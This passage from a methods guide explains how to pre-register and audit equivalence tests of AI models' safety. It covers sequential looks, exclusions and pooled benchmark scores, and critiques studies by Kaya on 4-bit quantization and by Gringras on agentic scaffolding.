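| Margin and its reason | 2 pp, from the abuse team's capacity and the protection to preserve | With a margin of 2.5 pp, B passes |
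| Resampling unit | Whole requests | With single prompts, the interval ends at +1.9 pp and B passes |
| Verdict for each interval | B passes only if the upper end is below +2 pp | If "no significant difference" is enough, B passes |
| Families of contrasts | One primary comparison, and four secondary ones with Holm's procedure | With 36 more comparisons in the family, the warning about repeated attempts is no longer significant |
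| Exclusions | Technical faults only | Without 10 of the prompts on which only B failed, the difference is +0.3 pp and B passes |
| Stopping rule | One analysis, after all 250 requests | If the evaluator tests until B passes, an unsafe model has many chances |

Ten prompts are only 0.5% of the test, and an evaluator could easily find ten that look ambiguous. The plan could therefore say:

The evaluator sends all 2,000 prompts to both models and computes the interval only once, after every answer has a label. If a fault still prevents an answer after five attempts, or if the logs show the wrong prompt or model version, the evaluator removes that prompt for both models. Whoever applies these rules does not see the labels. The evaluator reports how many removals came from each model's run, then repeats the decision counting B as unsafe and A as safe on every removed prompt.

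A registration date proves that the plan existed on that day, but not that the evaluator hadn't already seen results. A drug trial may take years to produce data, but an evaluator can send 2,000 prompts to B in an afternoon and register the plan that evening. The plan should therefore list every earlier test of the models. Gringras, for example, discloses a pilot of about 130 cases per configuration, which he used only to check the software and then discarded. A developer can give stronger assurance by withholding access to B until an outside evaluator has registered the plan.

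### Looking at the results early

Suppose B is exactly 2 pp worse than A, and the evaluator checks the interval as answers come in and stops as soon as B passes. As with the second batch of requests earlier, each extra look gives B another chance to pass by luck. Five equally spaced looks raise the probability that B passes from 2.5% to about 7%, and 20 looks raise it to about 12%. If the evaluator never runs out of prompts and keeps checking, B will eventually pass.

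In a group-sequential design, the evaluator fixes the number of looks in advance and widens the interval at each one, which brings the total chance back to 2.5%. Pocock's design, from 1977, widens every interval by the same factor. O'Brien and Fleming's, from 1979, has very wide intervals at first and a nearly ordinary one at the end. Always-valid intervals go further and let the evaluator look after every answer and stop at any time. One common version for large samples extends by this many standard errors:

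√((1 + 1/x) × (ln(1 + x) + 2 ln 20))

Here x is proportional to the number of requests, and the evaluator chooses the scale in advance. The table uses a scale that sets x to 8 at 250 requests, which makes the interval there about as narrow as possible.

| Requests so far | Single look | Pocock, five looks | O'Brien–Fleming, five looks | Always valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3.36 |
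| 100 | | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.12 |
| 150 | | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3.06 |
| 200 | | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3.04 |
| 250 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 3.04 |

To keep 90% power, the evaluator must plan for about 21% more requests with Pocock's design but only about 3% more with O'Brien and Fleming's. With either design, the study may stop early and use fewer than planned. For A and B, an always-valid interval after 250 requests would run from −1.5 to +3.1 pp, and making it as narrow as the ordinary interval would take about 2.4 times as many requests. Always-valid intervals suit the monitoring of a live service, where nobody knows in advance when data collection will end. For a planned replacement, O'Brien and Fleming's design is usually the better choice.

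The evaluator can also stop early and keep A in service if B looks unsafe. This does not require a wider interval, because it cannot increase the chance of wrongly approving B.

### A rerun after 150 prompts

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, extended one comparison after seeing an unclear result. The study compared each of three small chat models with a copy quantized to 4 bits per weight. In the main test, each model received a harmful request and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and Kaya measured how often it then produced harmful content. The equivalence margin was 5 percentage points in either direction.

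Kaya wanted to know whether changes in refusal came from the specific rounding errors or would follow any disturbance of the same size, and so built full-precision models with various errors added to their weights. One of these rebuilt models contained the real rounding errors, so it should have behaved like the 4-bit copy. On the first 150 prompts, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B was harmful 4.7 pp more often than the original, but this rebuilt model was harmful only 0.7 pp more often. The difference between the two was −4.0 pp, with a 95% interval of −9.3 to +1.3. That interval includes both zero and −5, so the check neither succeeded nor failed.

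Kaya then ran the rebuilt model on all 562 prompts. Its increase was 4.8 pp, compared with 6.2 pp for the 4-bit copy, so the gap shrank to −1.4 pp. If the new prompts vary as much as the first 150, the interval for that gap is roughly −4.1 to +1.3 pp, which lies within the margin.

A researcher who extends only the disappointing checks will get the desired answer too often. If this had been a primary test that stopped at 150 prompts when the result was significant and continued to 562 otherwise, a 5% threshold would have produced false positives about 9% of the time. The rerun does little harm here because it repeated a check on a control, it used the same full set of prompts as the main test, and Kaya reports the first result. The 412 new prompts alone also give a gap of only about −0.5 pp.

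Elsewhere in Kaya's study, a large increase in harmful answers mostly disappeared on new prompts, which shows why a fresh test is worthwhile. On the 200 jailbreak prompts used for development, the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied 14.5 pp less often than the original, and the 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B complied 10.0 pp more often. On 400 new prompts, Llama's drop was 10.3 pp and still highly significant, but Qwen3-4B's increase was only 3.8 pp and no longer significant after correction.

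Another departure is harder to excuse. The plan called for people to label 100 more pairs of replies if the judge model agreed too little with the human labels. Agreement fell below the registered threshold for two of the three models, but nobody labelled the extra pairs. Qwen2.5-3B's increase was 6.2 pp by the judge's labels and 19.4 pp (interval +6.0 to +33.4) by the human labels. In the largest group of replies, each labelled pair represents almost 16 prompts, so changing one label can move the human estimate by 2.8 pp. The extra labels would have made that estimate more precise. Kaya, who was also the only annotator, lists this and other changes in an appendix. Kaya published the plan with the study's code, but the dated history showing when each part was written is in a private repository, available only on request, which is weaker evidence of the plan's date than a public registration.

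### The design of *Safety Under Scaffolding*

Gringras's study suits an audit because it applies most of the methods described so far and reports enough detail to check them. The revision dated October 2026 compares direct prompting with ReAct (the tool-using scaffold mentioned earlier), a multi-agent scaffold and map-reduce. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first may revise it once. Map-reduce splits the question into parts, sends each part to a separate call and merges the replies.

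Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, each answered 2,617 test items in all four configurations. The items come from BBQ (social bias), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), a set of questions on sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes), and a combination of XSTest and OR-Bench (refusals). Gringras analysed 60,112 of the resulting 62,808 answers.

Gringras justifies the registered margin of 2 percentage points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision, and adds that it is smaller than the spread between models on any of the benchmarks. The choice is a judgement and isn't based on a calculation of harm, which would be difficult because a "safe" answer means something different on each benchmark.

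Gringras computed the intervals by resampling whole test items 2,000 times, which is right for a claim about how these six models would answer similar items. The study applied Holm's procedure to the three scaffold contrasts. It reports safe rates, so from here on a negative difference means the scaffold did worse.

| Scaffold | Difference in safe rate | 95% interval | Holm p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
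| ReAct | −0.8 pp | −1.2 to −0.2 | 0.017 | Worse, but equivalent |
| Multi-agent | −0.8 pp | −1.5 to −0.2 | 0.017 | Worse, but equivalent |
| Map-reduce | −7.3 pp | −8.1 to −6.4 | below 0.001 | Worse by more than the margin |

ReAct's small effect is less surprising given how the scaffold worked. It called the model a second time only if the model had used a tool, which happened in 3,517 of 14,441 logged runs. In the other three quarters, ReAct was a single call with a longer prompt. The result is therefore little evidence about agents that rely heavily on tools.

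### What the pooled verdict combines

The pooled differences are averages over four benchmarks, weighted by the number of answers. Gringras also tested each benchmark separately against the same margin.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | −0.2 pp (equivalent) | −7.6 pp | −8.3 pp |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 pp (equivalent) | +2.1 pp | +0.2 pp |
| Truthfulness | +0.6 pp (equivalent) | +4.1 pp | −19.4 pp |
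| Refusals | −5.2 pp | −0.5 pp (equivalent) | +6.7 pp |
| Average with equal weights | −1.1 pp | −0.5 pp | −5.2 pp |

Only 4 of the 12 contrasts are equivalent. In another 6, the whole 90% interval lies beyond the margin, with 4 on the worse side and 2 on the better side. The last 2 are inconclusive. The multi-agent scaffold passes the pooled test because a large loss on bias questions and a gain on truthfulness nearly cancel. ReAct passes because three unchanged benchmarks dilute its loss on refusals.

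ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold would both still pass if the benchmarks were weighted equally. A rough calculation from the benchmark intervals gives 90% intervals of −1.6 to −0.6 pp for ReAct and −1.0 to 0.0 pp for the multi-agent scaffold. ReAct's average would be −2.5 pp with half of the weight on refusals, and the multi-agent scaffold's would be −2.8 pp with half on bias. A developer who required non-inferiority on every benchmark would reject all three scaffolds.

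Gringras acknowledges much of this. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (2026), an account of the study's first version, he calls the multi-agent scaffold's pooled equivalence result "misleading". The October paper describes the individual benchmark results as primary and the pooled results as a summary. But it claims that ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold have "negligible or almost negligible" effects on safety, which its benchmark results contradict.

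The benchmark figures are averages too. In half of the bias questions, the passage doesn't contain the answer and the model should say so, while in the other half the passage does contain it. The multi-agent scaffold raised accuracy on the first kind from 96.8% to 98.6% and lowered it on the second from 84.9% to 67.9%. The critic may have made models too cautious to give answers that the passage contained. That would be a real fault, but not an increase in prejudice, which is how a reader might interpret the overall drop of 7.6 pp on a bias benchmark.

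The refusal benchmark has 375 harmless requests, which the model should answer, and 125 harmful ones. A scaffold that lowered refusal rates by 10 pp on both kinds would therefore gain 5 pp in measured safety. Something like this happened under map-reduce. GPT-5.2's refusal rate on harmless requests fell from 57.1% to 37.1%, but Llama 4's refusal rate on harmful requests also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%. A developer worried about misuse would need to see separate results for the two kinds of request before counting the +6.7 pp as an improvement.

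Opposite effects on different models can also cancel in a pooled score. Map-reduce changed the pooled sycophancy score by only 0.2 pp, with an interval that extended past the equivalence margin by less than 0.1 pp. But Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 pp and Llama 4's rose by 18.8 pp, so the average was not useful to either developer.

Anyone who runs these tests through map-reduce would see the large loss, but part of it comes from the test format. Most of the questions are multiple choice, and when the scaffold split a question into separate calls, it usually left out the answer options. Gringras put the options back for 200 bias and truthfulness questions, which recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models and none of it for Llama 4. Users who type ordinary questions have no answer options to lose, so −7.3 pp is a poor prediction of the harm they would see.

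### Departures from the plan

Gringras lists nine departures from the registered plan and marks four as resolved because the revised analysis returned to the plan on those points. A reader can judge each of the other five by asking whether the verdict would change without it.

The registered estimator was a mixed model with a term for each test item. Gringras replaced it with a logistic regression whose standard errors account for clustering by item, and reports that the diagnostics from fitting the mixed model are no longer available, so nobody can check why it was unsuitable. The damage is limited to the p-values, because the differences and the equivalence tests come from raw rates and the bootstrap.

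The added model matters more, because the finding that both of the milder scaffolds are slightly harmful depends on it. Gringras registered five models and added Mistral Large 2 before unblinding the results. Mistral had the largest loss, or tied for the largest, under both scaffolds (−2.8 pp with ReAct and −3.9 pp with the multi-agent scaffold). Without Mistral, the pooled differences would be roughly −0.3 and −0.2 pp, and probably neither would be significant. The equivalence verdicts would still hold.

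Gringras added the sycophancy benchmark in an addendum to the registration. The items first registered as sycophancy turned out to test factual knowledge about AI systems, such as whether a model uses self-attention, so he kept them as a control and registered a new set. The correction was sensible, but it helped the multi-agent scaffold, which gained 2.1 pp on the new items. Without those items, the scaffold's pooled difference would be about −1.4 pp, and the lower end of a rough 90% interval would be about −2.0 pp, at the equivalence margin. The scaffold's pooled equivalence may therefore depend on the added benchmark.

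The 2,696 excluded answers fall into four groups:

| Reason | Answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered the sycophancy questions instead of Gemini 3 Pro | 2,000 |
| The answer was empty | 625 |
| The stored prompt belonged to another item (GPT-5.2) | 66 |
| The judge model failed repeatedly | 5 |

Gringras had to remove the answers from the wrong model, whatever they contained. Removing the 625 empty answers is harder to justify, because they were not a random sample and removing them affects the results. Of these, 519 had reached the output limit, which a configuration error had set for scaffolds at 1,024 tokens per answer instead of the planned 2,048. Subtracting each model's analysed answers from its planned total shows that more than half of the empty ones came from Gemini 3 Pro. Map-reduce raised the refusal score by 8.4 pp across all the analysed answers but by 6.7 pp across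 cases with an answer in both conditions, a difference of 1.7 pp, which is almost as large as the margin.

### What changed between February and October

Gringras first released the study in February 2026. Many readers will know only that version, and some of its claims did not survive.

| | February | October |
|---|---|---|
| Analysed answers | 62,808 | 60,112 |
| ReAct | −0.7 pp | −0.8 pp |
| Multi-agent | −0.6 pp, not significant | −0.8 pp, significant |
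| Map-reduce | −7.3 pp | −7.3 pp |
| Gain on bias questions without answer options | +16.2 pp | +4.8 pp |
| Reliability of a combined safety score | 0.000 (0.000 to 0.752) | 0.251 (0.000 to 0.879) |

The reliability coefficient in the last row estimates how far a model's average score reflects a lasting difference between models, and not just the benchmarks and scaffolds in the test:

G = variance between models / (variance between models + error variance)

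A coefficient of 1 would mean that models keep their ranking with any similar set of benchmarks and scaffolds, while 0 would mean that the ranking is worthless. In October, the variance between models was about 0.00069, a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. The coefficient of 0.251 implies an error with a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points, which is larger than the differences between models that the ranking is supposed to show.

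The coefficient rose from 0.000 to 0.251 because of the exclusions. On the data before exclusions, it is still 0.00. Removing the mislabelled Gemini answers left no sycophancy results for Gemini, so Gringras calculated the coefficient from the other five models. Both intervals cover most of the possible range, and a bootstrap that resamples five models is unreliable, so the increase is no evidence that combined scores work.

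The February claims were too strong for the same reason. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* treats the 0.000 as proof that no combined score is reliable and calls separate reporting "a mathematical necessity". An interval that reaches 0.752 cannot prove this. In October, Gringras correctly concludes only that the interval is too wide to justify using a combined score for deployment decisions.

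The registration status of some results also changed. The February account describes the experiment on answer formats as a separately registered, confirmatory study that passed all 18 checks. The October version calls the same experiment exploratory, with a design that Gringras fixed before collecting the data, and no longer gives an overall count of passes. It also drops the claim that 40% to 89% of map-reduce's loss came from the question format and the rest from worse alignment or from scoring. Another registered experiment was planned with new test items, but all 600 were already in the main study, and Gringras now presents those results as descriptive.

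### Specification curves and the scoring method

A specification curve shows how much a result depends on the analyst's choices. The analyst repeats the analysis with every combination of a set of defensible choices and plots the estimates from lowest to highest. Gringras registered 29 such choices and planned between 1,000 and 2,000 combinations. The paper's main curve has 18 combinations, from three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models and two ways of handling answers that the software could not read. A second, exploratory curve varies nine choices in 384 combinations.

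The results are odds ratios, the odds of a safe answer with the scaffold divided by the odds without it, so a value below 1 means the scaffold did worse. For map-reduce, all 18 odds ratios are between 0.51 and 0.73 and significant. In the exploratory curve, 249 of the 256 combinations that include map-reduce give odds ratios below 1. The direction of this result doesn't depend on one convenient choice.

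The result for the multi-agent scaffold is less stable. The pooled analysis shows a small but significant loss (p = 0.017), but 74.2% of the exploratory combinations show a significant improvement, so the loss is not a dependable finding. Excluding Opus 4.6, which Gringras tested and also used to build most of the software, makes both small losses non-significant and reduces map-reduce's loss to 5.6 percentage points.

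A specification curve covers only the choices the analyst includes. The main curve leaves out Opus or DeepSeek, one at a time, but never Mistral, the model added after registration. All the combinations of choices also use the same data, so 18 significant results are not 18 independent confirmations.

The scoring method can matter more than anything on the main curve. Gringras compared the registered judge model with a simpler program that looks for typical refusal phrases. On 11,622 answers, the two agreed only moderately beyond chance (a kappa of 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement). The program often mistook a long, explanatory refusal for partial compliance. Harmful information leaked in 39.3% of the separate calls within scaffolds according to the program, compared with 4.4% according to the judge. One exploratory change for DeepSeek went from −14.2 to +3.6 pp when the scoring method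 changed. Relying on the program would have made four of the five exploratory findings that Gringras checked false, reversed or exaggerated.

A ranking can reverse when the question format changes. On multiple-choice sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% and Opus scored 42.1%. When they answered the same questions freely, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and Opus scored 75.0%. Software scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the free-form answers, so the reversal may come from the format, the scoring or both.

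Gringras found the most instructive error by reading the answers. In a small test of commercial agent software, one product appeared to score 48 percentage points lower than another on factual questions. The scoring program looked for a single capital letter, so it recorded an answer beginning "I can determine that..." as option I. Correcting the error reduced the gap to 15 points. No specification curve had detected it, because every combination would have used the same faulty program.

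### Questions for a reader

A reader can apply these questions to any finished comparison:

- Can outsiders see the registered plan and its date, and what had the evaluator already seen by then?
- Why is the margin the size it is, and would the evaluator accept that much additional harm on each benchmark?
- Does the verdict hold for each benchmark and each model, or only for the average?
- How many answers are missing, and do they come mostly from one model or condition?
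- Does the verdict change if the reader undoes each departure from the plan?
- When did the evaluator look at the results, and what would have happened after a different one?
- Has a person compared a sample of raw answers with their labels?
- Do the claims differ from those in an earlier version, and does the evaluator explain why?
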